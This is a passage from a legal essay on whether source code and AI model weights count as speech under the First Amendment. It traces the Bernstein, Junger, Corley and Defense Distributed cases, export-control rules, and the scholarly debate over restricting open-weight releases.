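Once the panel had decided that source code was expressive, the licensing scheme was hard to defend because it lacked two of the Freedman safeguards. The president could hold an application indefinitely, and no court could review a refusal. Since the scheme failed on those grounds, Fletcher did not need to decide whether the government also had to go to court itself.

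The government compared its encryption rules to a law requiring building permits, which officials could in theory use to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant. Fletcher replied that a building permit gives officials only an occasional chance to do this, whereas the encryption rules regularly put scientific writing in front of a censor. She cited a National Research Council report in which software vendors said they had reason to keep quiet about their complaints because they depended on the regulators' goodwill.

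Fletcher also rejected the idea that Bernstein had lost little because the rules covered only exports. The First Amendment protected his right to speak to foreigners as well as Americans, and a website reaches both. A law implementing an AI treaty would face the same objection if it restricted only publication to foreign readers.

The decision gives less guidance on dangerous code, because the government did not argue that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger the country. Such a danger might have justified even a prior restraint. If officials could show that a researcher's code would let an amateur shut down hospitals next week, they would have an argument that the panel never considered.

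### What the panel left undecided

Fletcher called the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and she did not decide whether the encryption rules were content-based. She also expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros a processor executes. Bernstein's work did not involve object code, and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers used it to communicate.

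The judgment was broader than this reasoning. Patel's order had covered encryption software, devices and technology, insofar as the rules applied to Bernstein's publications. The government asked the panel to narrow the order, but the panel declined because it would have had to rewrite the regulations line by line. Someone who read only the order might therefore think the panel had ruled on object code.

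Judge Bright joined Fletcher's opinion but accepted that source code also controls computers, and that the First Amendment does not protect that function. He suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case. In dissent, Judge Nelson compared encryption code to the parts of a machine. He thought exporting it was more like conduct than speech, because most people who obtain it want to protect their messages rather than discuss the code. He would have rejected the facial challenge and let the district court consider whether the rules violated Bernstein's own rights as an academic.

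Fletcher looked at what cryptographers do with source code, while Nelson looked at what most recipients do with it. The researcher's training code would probably do well under Fletcher's approach and badly under Nelson's, at least if many more people ran it than read it.

### How Bernstein's case ended

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that Bernstein's case ended when the State Department settled with him and allowed him to post the paper and the code, but the court records show a different sequence.

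The government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges. On September 30, 1999, after a vote of the court's active judges, Chief Judge Hug granted the request and withdrew the panel's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Because a withdrawn opinion is not precedent, Fletcher's reasoning binds no court, including the district courts of the Ninth Circuit, although judges elsewhere can still find it persuasive.

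The larger panel never heard the case. In January 2000 the government relaxed its rules to let people generally post publicly available encryption source code after notifying officials, without waiting for a licence. Bernstein's chronology of filings, *Bernstein v. United States*, records that the court cancelled the rehearing later that month. In March both sides recommended returning the case to Patel, and the Ninth Circuit did so on April 11. The chronology lists no settlement.

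Bernstein filed a new complaint in January 2002, arguing that the revised rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing that October, a government lawyer assured Patel that regulators did not want researchers at conferences to email them after every change to an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the revised rules were constitutional. According to Bernstein's press release *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), she wrote that he could return "if and when there is a concrete threat of enforcement" against him.

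The sources differ on the date of the dismissal and the legal ground for it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the ruling to July 8 and says Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown a sufficient injury. Brockmeier also gives standing as the reason, but dates the ruling to July 28 and adds that Patel dismissed the claims against the State Department in October. McCullagh (2003) reported the dismissal on October 15. Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to, attributes the dismissal to ripeness, meaning the dispute was not yet concrete enough for a court to decide. Patel's reference to a future "concrete threat" is consistent with either ground. Either way, the government won the dismissal and the revised rules stayed in force.

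Bernstein could fairly claim some practical success, because the government had given up much of what he objected to. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a blog post, accused the government of softening its rules whenever they seemed likely to be struck down. The timing of the changes in 2000 and 2002 supports that, though software companies had also lobbied hard for looser controls. A government defending limits on AI publication could also relax them to avoid a ruling, and researchers might then be allowed to publish without setting a court precedent.

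### Karn and Junger: the same controls in other courts

In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. When Karn asked about a floppy disk containing source code from the book, the department classified the disk as a munition, and Karn challenged the department's rules.

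Judge Richey ruled for the government in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) in March, less than a month before Patel first ruled for Bernstein. He assumed without deciding that the code was speech and applied the O'Brien test. He considered the rules content-neutral because the government was worried about foreign targets using the disk to encrypt their messages, not about the ideas the code expressed. Karn argued that the restriction was pointless when anyone could buy the book and type in the code, but Richey would not second-guess the executive's judgment about the harm to national security.

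Karn appealed, but the Commerce Department took over the controls before the D.C. Circuit could rule. In 1997 the court sent the case back without deciding the free speech question, so Karn's case, like Bernstein's, produced no appellate precedent on source code.

Richey and Patel disagreed mainly because they applied different tests. Richey asked why the government was restricting the code, and a national security purpose was sufficient under O'Brien. Patel and the Ninth Circuit panel asked whether the licensing procedure limited officials' discretion, and a procedure that didn't was unconstitutional even if its purpose was good. A regulator who wants to control AI code through licences would therefore much prefer Richey's approach.

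A case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, did set a precedent. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. In 1997 the Commerce Department decided that its export controls covered four of his five programs. It allowed him to export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said that an electronic version would need a licence if it included the controlled software. The district court ruled against him in 1998 because it considered encryption code "inherently functional".

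The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it as "an expressive means" of sharing what they know about programming. He compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He said courts should consider the code's function later, when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

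Junger did not win the right to post his programs, however. Martin discussed intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them. He did not apply the test, because the record did not show whether national security outweighed the free exchange of encryption code. He struck down none of the rules. Because the government had changed them after the oral argument, he sent the case back to the district court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new version.

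### Corley: protected speech and a valid ban

Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) shows that a programmer may gain little from winning the argument that code is speech. Film studios encrypted their DVDs so that only licensed players could show them. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, and two collaborators wrote DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an article about DeCSS on his website and attached the program's source code and object code.

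Eight studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans distributing tools designed mainly to defeat technical protections on copyrighted works. After a trial, a federal judge in New York ordered Corley not to post DeCSS or knowingly link to copies of it elsewhere. Corley could still publish articles about DeCSS and criticise the law.

The Second Circuit agreed with Corley that computer programs can be speech. It said that experienced programmers can often read object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel had declined to consider. Rozenshtein writes that courts have wisely avoided repeating Patel's view that object code is speech, but this passage in Corley comes fairly close to repeating it.

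The court nevertheless upheld the injunction. It reasoned that DeCSS had a speech component, which told programmers how the decryption worked, and a nonspeech component, which unlocked the DVD. The law the studios sued under targeted the nonspeech component, so it was content-neutral and had to meet only intermediate scrutiny. The court found that preventing people from breaking into copyrighted films was a substantial interest, and that Corley had not suggested a narrower way to stop a program that anyone in the world could download instantly and run with little effort.

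Corley argued that the order would prevent some legitimate communication, and the judges agreed. They reasoned that they had to tolerate either some loss of speech or some illegal decryption, and that Congress had already made that choice. Corley did not take the case to the Supreme Court.

This reasoning could easily extend to the researcher's training code. Congress could ban the distribution of programs designed mainly to produce models that break into computer systems, and say that it was concerned with what the programs do. The researcher would reply that DeCSS unlocked DVDs almost immediately, while her code does nothing harmful until someone uses weeks of computing time to train a model and then uses that model in an attack. The more an attacker has to learn from the code and build for himself, the more the government's concern seems to be with the knowledge the code conveys.

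Corley is compatible with the Ninth Circuit panel's decision, because the panel objected to a licensing procedure, while the Second Circuit reviewed a statutory ban that a court had applied after a trial. A law implementing an AI treaty might therefore be more vulnerable if it set up a flexible licensing system than if it flatly banned a clearly defined kind of program, even though licensing would let officials approve harmless releases.

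### Kerr's padlock and the best reply to it

The legal scholar Orin Kerr thought the court's reasoning in Junger was too broad. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Kerr imagined the inventor of a new padlock who wants to explain how it works. The inventor could write a description, but a person would learn more by taking the lock apart. By Martin's reasoning, the lock is then an expressive means for exchanging ideas about locks. Kerr added that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one. If an object or act is speech whenever people can learn about it from the thing itself, then everything is speech, and courts can no longer use the First Amendment to distinguish speech from conduct.

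Martin's opinion offers only a partial answer to Kerr's objection. Courts weigh the function of code when they review a regulation, so protected code can still be regulated, as Corley soon confirmed. But Kerr argues that a padlock should not get First Amendment review at all, and Martin's sentence, read literally, gives no reason to exclude it.

A better reply is that programmers write source code in a notation with its own grammar, and they choose names, add comments and arrange the steps so that other programmers can follow it. A padlock has no notation, so someone who examines it must work out the inventor's ideas from its mechanism. Epps's *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, in which law professors supported Bernstein, similarly argued that program code is language and that its function does not determine how far the First Amendment protects it.

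Kerr's objection is least persuasive against code like Snuffle, which communicated something beyond its own workings. Bernstein had left out the hash function, so the program he submitted could not encrypt anything. Cryptographers could still learn a general method from it, and Bernstein used it to make a political argument that the export rules drew a line in the wrong place.

The reply is weaker for a finished program that someone posts only for others to run. Such a program is written in the same notation as Snuffle, but hardly anyone may read it. Rozenshtein would protect code only where its expressive role outweighs its functional one, which would exclude many such programs. That rule would be hard to apply, because the same file can teach a student and help someone commit a crime. Martin's approach avoids classifying the file first, but it would make the government justify rules about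 a great deal of ordinary software.

### What "code is speech" leaves out

Junger binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and Corley binds those in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. In those states, the government would have to justify a ban on the researcher's training code under intermediate or strict scrutiny, depending on the ban's aim. It could not defend the ban merely by saying that code runs on a computer. The Supreme Court has not decided when source code is speech.

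The slogan "code is speech" goes further than the Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, has called his case a landmark that established code as speech. But his Ninth Circuit victory lasted less than five months, and even that opinion said that much software is not expressive. Rozenshtein's narrower reading is that something can be speech even if it is code. This is much easier to defend, but it leaves open whether a particular file is speech, including a file of model weights that no programmer can read as instructions.

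The cases also don't support reading the slogan to mean that protected code is safe from regulation. No appellate decision still in force has struck down an export control on source code, and in Corley the Second Circuit upheld a ban on code that it accepted was speech. The researcher could cite Junger to get First Amendment review of a restriction on her training code, but the government would cite Corley in response.

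## Defense Distributed and the export of technical data

The arms export rules that first stopped Bernstein also cover "technical data", the information needed to design, make or use weapons, such as blueprints and repair manuals. The Ninth Circuit has upheld convictions for sending such data abroad without a licence, even when it was unclassified, but the defendants in those cases were dealing with particular foreign buyers or governments. The law is much less settled when someone offers the data to everyone, as the Texas company Defense Distributed began doing in 2012 with computer files for printing guns.

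### Edler, Posey and Chi Mak

Vernon Edler and his company had no licence when they gave a French aerospace firm data on making missile components. The trial court fined the company $25,000 and gave Edler a suspended two-year sentence with ten weekends in jail. In United States v. Edler Industries (1978), the Ninth Circuit agreed that the government could control such data, since a ban on exporting a weapon would achieve little if anyone could export the blueprints.

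But the court saw that a broad reading of the statute could obstruct ordinary scientific exchange, so it added two limits. The data had to relate significantly and directly to a specific item on the Munitions List, the government's list of controlled weapons. If the data had both peaceful and military uses, the exporter also had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Edler's trial had not applied these limits, so the court ordered a new one.

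George Posey sold manuals for military and commercial aircraft, most of which he obtained from the government through Freedom of Information Act requests. Investigators caught an associate boarding a flight to Argentina with manuals meant for South Africa. Posey argued that the First Amendment protected the export of information anyone could already get. In *United States v. Posey* (1989), Judge Norris rejected this argument and upheld his convictions. He reasoned that data harmless at home can be dangerous abroad, and that Posey's rule would lead the government to suppress it in both places, even to "purge the public libraries".

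Chi Mak was an engineer for a Navy contractor in California. In 2005 agents at Los Angeles airport found a disc in the luggage of his brother and sister-in-law, who were about to fly to Hong Kong. The disc held encrypted files about a project to make submarines quieter. A jury convicted Mak of attempting to export the data to China, among other charges, and the judge sentenced him to more than 24 years in prison.

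The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Mak* (2012). Judge Smith wrote that the export rules were content-neutral because they defined technical data by its function, and that they passed intermediate scrutiny. But Mak had not raised the First Amendment at trial, so he could win only by showing an obvious error. The decision also came three years before *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, in which the Supreme Court said that defining speech by its function or purpose can make a law content-based.

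### The limits that saved the rules

Smith gave two main reasons why the rules did not restrict too much speech. Prosecutors had to prove that Mak acted willfully, and they had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not already public. Both requirements would help the researcher, but perhaps less than she would hope.

Smith treated the willfulness requirement as satisfying Edler's rule about the recipient's intentions, although the two are different. Mak's jury was told that an act is willful if its purpose is to violate "a known legal duty". If the researcher posted her files after officials warned her that she needed a licence, she might well be acting willfully, even though she had no idea which of the thousands of people downloading them meant to attack a hospital. Edler's rule would protect her better, unless a court decided that anyone who publishes a dangerous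 tool has reason to know that somebody will misuse it.

Whether the Constitution requires the public-information exclusion is also uncertain. At Posey's trial, the government dropped one arms export charge after a former Defense Department official testified that the department treated documents released under the Freedom of Information Act as public. But Judge Norris upheld Posey's conviction under a separate anti-apartheid law that had no such exclusion, and said the Constitution did not require one. In *Mak*, Judge Smith later cited the exclusion as a reason the arms rules were constitutional. If a government removed the exclusion from rules on AI, it could rely on *Posey*, at least for private shipments abroad, and a researcher challenging the rules could rely on *Mak*.

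The government's own lawyers were more cautious than the Ninth Circuit. When the State Department asked in 1981 for advice on revising its technical data rules, the Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Office of Munitions Control, Department of State* (1981) warned that some applications would be unconstitutional prior restraints and recommended that the State Department narrow the rules itself. A later Justice Department memo repeated two of the examples that had worried its lawyers: a university lecturer, and an engineer discussing theory at home with foreign friends.

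Later that month the Justice Department gave similar advice on the Commerce Department's rules. It thought a licensing system would probably be constitutional only if it was limited to exports likely to cause grave harm, but that a law that punished people afterwards could cover far more. An AI treaty that required licences for technical publications would therefore have been hard to defend by the executive branch's own standards in 1981.

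### The State Department and the printable pistol

Defense Distributed's best-known design was the Liberator, a single-shot, mostly plastic pistol made with a 3D printer. The company posted the files online for free, and they were downloaded hundreds of thousands of times. On May 8, 2013, the State Department sent a letter demanding that the company take the files down. Officials believed that the files might be technical data and that posting them online exported them, because foreigners could download them.

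The company removed the files and asked the department which ones the rules covered. Officials took nearly two years to answer and refused to exempt most of the files. Meanwhile, other websites continued to host copies. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, then sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have let the company publish the files while the case continued. The district court denied the request.

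The Fifth Circuit upheld that refusal by two votes to one in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016). Judge Davis reasoned that if the court wrongly refused the injunction, the company would lose its right to publish for a few years, but if the court wrongly granted it, new gun files would spread to foreign websites and stay there "essentially forever", whatever the courts decided later. He concluded that the district court could reasonably prefer the first risk.

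Davis expressly declined to decide whether the files were speech, whether posting them was an export, which level of scrutiny applied, or whether the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. Citing the case as approval of limits on publishing technical files therefore overstates what it decided.

The reasoning about irreversible harm would still be very useful to a government trying to stop an open-weight release. But almost anything posted online is hard to withdraw, so a court that always gave this factor so much weight would rarely let a publisher go ahead during a lawsuit. American law usually presumes that the government may not block publication in advance.

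### Judge Jones's dissent

Judge Jones thought the majority had avoided the only important question. She first argued that Congress had used "export" in its ordinary sense of sending goods to another country, which an American does not do by putting free information on an American website, even if a foreigner may read it. At the time, the State Department's definition also covered "deemed exports", or disclosures to foreigners within the United States, so a foreign visitor could in theory have caused an export by reading a gun magazine in a public library.

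The department answered that its rules did not restrict libraries, bookshops or open conferences. Jones found this incoherent, because foreigners can use all of them and the internet had become "the quintessential 'public domain.'" The department had also argued that the exclusion covered only information that was already public, which would not protect someone publishing a discovery. Jones asked whether the news site CNET should have sought approval in 2013 before publishing a document on the requirements for surveillance drones.

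On the First Amendment, she considered the rules content-based because they covered files about guns but not files about jewellery or kitchen supplies. She distinguished *Mak*, whose defendant had tried to send secret submarine technology to China on a disc. The government said a gun file works "at the push of a button", but she pointed out that a user also needs software to convert the file, a printer, materials and some knowledge of how to treat and assemble the parts. She thought such a file differed from a blueprint only in degree.

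She would also have found the licensing scheme an unlawful prior restraint. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought it "advisable", they had missed their own deadlines, and Congress had excluded their decisions from ordinary court review. The scheme had none of the three Freedman safeguards.

The government argued that blocking the files would protect relations with countries whose gun laws were stricter than America's. In a footnote to her dissent, Jones called it "dangerous and unprecedented" to censor speech at home for that purpose without specific findings and prohibitions. An AI treaty and a carefully drafted statute could supply such findings, although she did not say that they would be enough.

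A dissent does not bind any court. The Fifth Circuit (2017) refused to rehear the case with all its active judges, and the Supreme Court then declined to review it, according to CertPool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

The State Department settled in June 2018. It agreed to let the company publish the files, to exempt them temporarily while it changed its rules, and to pay almost $40,000 towards the company's legal costs. The agreement ended that lawsuit before any court had ruled on whether the 2013 demand violated the First Amendment.

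Several states, led by Washington, immediately sued to stop the settlement from taking effect. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle blocked the exemption on July 31, 2018 and struck it down the following year. He relied on administrative law, reasoning that the department had not given Congress the required notice or adequately explained why files it had recently called a security threat were now harmless. He considered the First Amendment irrelevant to those claims because they concerned whether the department had followed the proper procedure for lifting its own restriction.

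In January 2020 the government tried again with formal rules that moved most civilian firearms, and the related files, from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. Another Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the printable gun files that March. The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing decisions about what belongs on the Munitions List. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on free speech either.

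The transfer took effect that May, but it did not end federal control of the files. According to the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021), anyone who wants to post a file that a machine can use to make a complete gun, or its frame or receiver, needs a Commerce Department licence first. The department's guidance extends this requirement to design files that software can convert to that form with little or no help from the user. The licensing requirement now covers a narrower category of files than before, and none of these rulings settled whether it is constitutional.

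### New Jersey and the Third Circuit

In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing the files for the state's residents. In November, the legislature made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun, unless the recipient is a licensed manufacturer. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes the "years of procedural maneuvering" that followed. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2022 that a Texas judge should not have transferred the company's claims to New Jersey, but the New Jersey court refused to send them back.

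The Third Circuit finally addressed the free speech claim on February 12, 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), Judge Krause held for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment can cover computer code but does not cover "purely functional code". The person relying on the First Amendment must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. She listed several things a court should consider:

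- whether the file is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
- what purpose the code serves
- what, if anything, it communicates

This test is harder for publishers to meet than the Sixth Circuit's approach in Junger, which protected source code in general and considered its function later. Krause rejected that court's comparison of code to a musical score because nobody uses a score for a purely functional purpose. She preferred to compare code to navigational charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products. She added that laws against distributing ransomware are not unconstitutional just because ransomware is code.

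The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its technical files did or which ideas they expressed. The complaint listed file formats and even included text files about federal gun laws, though the New Jersey statute plainly did not restrict such files. The district court had offered the company a chance to add the missing facts, but the company declined. Krause therefore did not decide whether printable gun files are speech, which level of scrutiny would apply to New Jersey's law, or whether the law was a prior restraint.

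She did reject the argument that the law was too vague, because it covered specific kinds of digital model that could perform a specific function. Drafters of an AI statute could likewise specify a function. The phrase "code that can train a model to break into computers" would at least raise a factual question that a jury could answer, while "dangerous AI research" might not.

The researcher could probably avoid the company's mistake by explaining that other scientists read her training code to check her method, describing what they learn from it and submitting their testimony. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) considered the ruling good news for technology companies on balance, because another appeals court had accepted that code can be speech. But in federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, the publisher now bears the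 burden, and a developer who posts a tool only for people to run may not be able to meet it.

In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but the justices requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on November 25. The Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) showed no decision as of December 2. The petition also includes a question about the transfer between courts, so the justices could take the case and decide it without ruling on the question about code.

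### Why export controls usually leave publication alone

Few scientists face a dispute like this, because governments normally exempt published work from export control. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists exclude technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research". Technology is in the public domain if someone has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Basic research means work to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles, "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim".

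The researcher's project would probably not meet the definition of basic research, because finding flaws in software is a practical aim. Once she published, she would not need to meet it, because the public domain exclusion covers published work whether or not its aim is practical.

The American counterpart is clearer about publishing. The Commerce Department's *§ 734.7 Published*, available in the eCFR, exempts unclassified technology and software from the controls once someone makes them available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting on a public website counts, and so does submitting a manuscript to a journal with the intention that it be made public if accepted, even if the editor or reviewers are foreign. The researcher could therefore send her paper to a British journal and post it online herself the same day without a licence.

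A neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) excludes technology and software that result from fundamental research and are "intended to be published". The American concept of fundamental research is broader than Wassenaar's basic research because it includes applied work that scientists ordinarily share. Under the State Department's version, which Smith quoted in *Mak*, university research no longer counts as fundamental if the university accepts restrictions on publishing the results.

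These rules reflect a policy that President Reagan set in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the government should classify it. Otherwise, the government should not restrict the research unless a statute provides for it. The George W. Bush administration reaffirmed the policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Because the policy is only a presidential directive, another president could withdraw it.

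Officials could also change the exclusions in the Commerce rules. Section 734.7 already has exceptions for some encryption software and for ready-to-print gun files, and officials could try to add one for AI training code. Multilateral export control has coexisted with the First Amendment mainly because it restricts transfers of information that its owners keep private. A treaty against open publication would restrict what Wassenaar exempts, so Wassenaar's record in American courts is weak evidence that such a treaty would survive there.

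### Is posting a file an export or a publication?

In practice, posting a file on an open website is both domestic publication and export, because it reaches people in Tehran as easily as people in Texas. A government worried about foreign weapons has no reason to care whether the sender chose the recipient. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and required a licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

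The constitutional argument for export controls depends on separating foreign recipients from domestic ones. Norris defended Posey's conviction on the ground that the government could stop data at the border while leaving it in American libraries. A ban on posting to the open internet also keeps the data from American readers, so a government that calls the ban an export control is relying on a justification that assumes Americans can still read the material.

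The government's best reply is that a publisher can screen its readers. It told the Fifth Circuit that Defense Distributed could have checked the citizenship of people who wanted the files. Jones dismissed this as "ludicrous" because people can lie about themselves online. Yet since 2020 the company has used similar screening, sending its files through encrypted transfers and refusing people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

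Screening out foreign users would be a plausible compromise under a treaty meant to keep a file from foreign buyers, and a court would probably ask why the government had not tried it before banning publication altogether. It might achieve very little for an open-weight release, since a single approved user could upload the weights to a foreign site within an hour. Screening would make even less sense for the researcher's paper, because her colleagues in Toronto and Zurich could no longer check her results. It would also let only Americans read about AI-assisted attacks, although the treaty is meant to protect every member country from them.

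## The dispute over whether model weights are speech

People wrote or drew the contents of the files in the encryption and printed-gun cases, but the researcher's training program produced the numbers in her weights file. No American court appears to have decided whether publishing such a file is speech, so most of the arguments come from lawyers writing since 2024.

The debate began when a Commerce Department agency asked for comments on models with widely available weights. A group led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned that export controls on weights might violate the First Amendment, citing the cases on source code. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) also argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from publishing open models. Rozenshtein wrote his article to answer the first of these comments.

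### What a weights file contains

A tiny model shows what weights do. Suppose a program guesses whether a film review is favourable by counting two words:

score = 2.1 × (uses of "wonderful") − 1.8 × (uses of "boring")

A model that scores reviews gives "wonderful" a weight of 2.1 and "boring" a weight of −1.8. A positive score means a favourable review. A programmer chose the formula, but training set the weights by starting with arbitrary values and adjusting them until the scores matched the labels people had given to a set of reviews. Anyone can see from the weights that "wonderful" is slightly stronger evidence than "boring".

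A large language model multiplies inputs by billions of weights arranged in many layers, and each layer after the first works on the results of the one before. A single weight means almost nothing by itself. The software that runs the model is comparatively short and can be the same for many models, so the difference between a model that writes poems and one that breaks into hospital networks is mostly in the weights.

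Model weights are difficult to classify. A computer scientist would normally call them data, because a separate program does the calculating. But changing them changes what the system does, much as rewriting a program would. Lawyers who oppose First Amendment protection for weights emphasise what they make a computer do, while the most detailed argument for protection starts from the fact that they are data.

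### The case against protection

Rozenshtein decides whether a file is speech mainly by looking at how people use it. He printed the source code for a toy model next to its weights. Someone who knows basic Python can follow the code, but even an expert can find no meaning in the numbers. Engineers have to run a model or analyse it with other software to learn about it. Rozenshtein accepts that there is no sharp line between speech and non-speech, but he thinks weights fall well on the non-speech side.

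He also considers the objection that weights are like scientific data. The raw output of a seismograph is hard to read too, and a ban on publishing it would surely raise a First Amendment question. He answers that seismologists publish readings so that others will know how the ground moved, whereas people mainly use weights to make a computer do something.

Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein took the argument further in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* (2024). They were defending SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful models. The governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon capable of mass casualties, or to take precautions against misuse. Since developers cannot control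 a model after publishing its weights, the bill would have prevented some open-weight releases.

The article first argues that no human writes model weights or can read them. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expressive when someone intends to convey a "particularized message" and the audience is likely to understand it. On this view, a file of weights fails both parts of the test.

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein's second argument is stronger because it holds even if weights are partly speech. SB 1047 restricted weights because of what a model could do, and courts have upheld restrictions of that kind on source code, which is much more expressive. In *Corley*, the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. They compare the bill to a ban on outdoor fires during a dry year, which does not become unconstitutional just because it also stops protesters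 from burning effigies.

Mark and Scher came to the same conclusion about weights in 2025. They argue that a skyscraper's structural plans communicate ideas to engineers and builders, but this does not give its elevator shafts First Amendment protection. They also point out that engineers discuss training algorithms all the time but do not discuss a model parameter by parameter. The web page for Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, describes the analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the supervising team's expertise, so the paper is not a settled authority.

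The most recent academic argument on this side is *Securing the Weights*, a conference presentation by Trevino and Nikolich (2026). They classify weights as mainly functional and releasing them as conduct. They add that security researchers treat weights as valuable operational assets that someone might steal or misuse. That treatment is fairly weak evidence that weights are not speech, because a film studio also guards the master copy of an unreleased film, which is speech.

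### The case for protection

Paradis (2024), a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, makes the fullest argument for protection in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He divides an AI system into inputs, outputs, algorithms and the model itself (the weights). He regards algorithms as instructions, and courts have usually reviewed limits on distributing instructions under intermediate scrutiny. But he thinks a language model's weights are data that encode a vast collection of human writing, so he argues that a law restricting how people compile and distribute "pure speech" of this kind should face strict scrutiny.

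Mark and Scher would protect the researcher's training algorithm but probably not her weights, while Paradis would give the weights more protection than the algorithm. If a court agreed with Paradis, a treaty drafter who assumed that restricting weights carried the least First Amendment risk would be wrong.

Paradis relies heavily on Moody v. NetChoice, which the Supreme Court decided in July 2024, a few weeks before he wrote. Florida and Texas had passed laws limiting how large social media companies could remove, rank or label posts. Justice Kagan's opinion sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the full range of the laws' applications. To guide those courts, she explained that a platform engages in protected expression when it compiles and organises other people's posts according to its own standards, even if it uses an algorithm to apply them.

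Paradis sees no principled reason to treat an AI developer differently from an editor. The developer chooses which texts to include in the training data and how much weight to give them. Copyright law likewise protects a compiler's selection and arrangement of material, even when nobody owns the material. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer quite differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. He notes that the Chinese government audits training data because it wants models to express approved ideas.

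He limits this argument to language models. A model of protein folding or the game of Go would get only the protection that scientific data normally receives. A treaty could then face strict scrutiny when it restricted a chatbot but a milder test when it restricted a system that designs toxic proteins. The researcher's model falls in between because she trained it largely on software, which is only sometimes speech.

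A newer version of the editorial argument comes from the think tank TechFreedom. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) mainly defends AI outputs, but he also says companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's objectives and design its safeguards. He rejects any test of how much human choice lies behind a particular result. Jackson Pollock did not know exactly where the paint would fall, but nobody doubts that his paintings are protected.

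### Compressed music and unreadable files

The first disagreement is about whether people must be able to read a file for it to be speech. Paradis points out that almost all electronic speech is unreadable in its stored form. A listener cannot hear a song by looking at the pits on a compact disc, and a song compressed for the internet is meaningless until software decodes it, but a ban on those files would still restrict music.

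He is right that the test cannot be whether people can read the raw weights. The film review example also supports him, because scientists often publish small sets of weights in their papers. A table of coefficients showing how strongly smoking predicts heart disease is plainly speech, even though a computer calculated the numbers. If two weights can be speech, two billion cannot be disqualified merely because they are numbers or because a computer calculated them.

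Opponents can still distinguish a model from a song. Software that decodes a song plays what the musicians recorded, but a model's output depends on the prompt, and the same weights can produce arguments for and against almost anything. Models do reproduce some training passages nearly word for word, but that is not what most people want from them. Paradis concedes that weights are not faithful copies and do not usually convey separate ideas as a sentence does, but he replies that existing doctrine requires neither.

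In Hurley (1995), a case about a parade in Boston, the Supreme Court said that "a narrow, succinctly articulable message is not a condition of constitutional protection". It gave Pollock's painting and Lewis Carroll's nonsense verse as examples of protected expression. This weakens the argument that weights are not speech because they contain no particular message. But it does not fully establish that weights are speech, since hardly anyone looks at weights the way people look at a Pollock painting.

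How people use the file therefore seems a better test than whether they can read it. The Third Circuit adopted a similar test in February 2026, when it decided the Defense Distributed case about printable guns. Lawyers writing in 2024 could not have considered that decision, which makes their question depend more on facts. The researcher would have to show that other scientists learn something from her weights.

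### Is choosing training data an editorial judgment?

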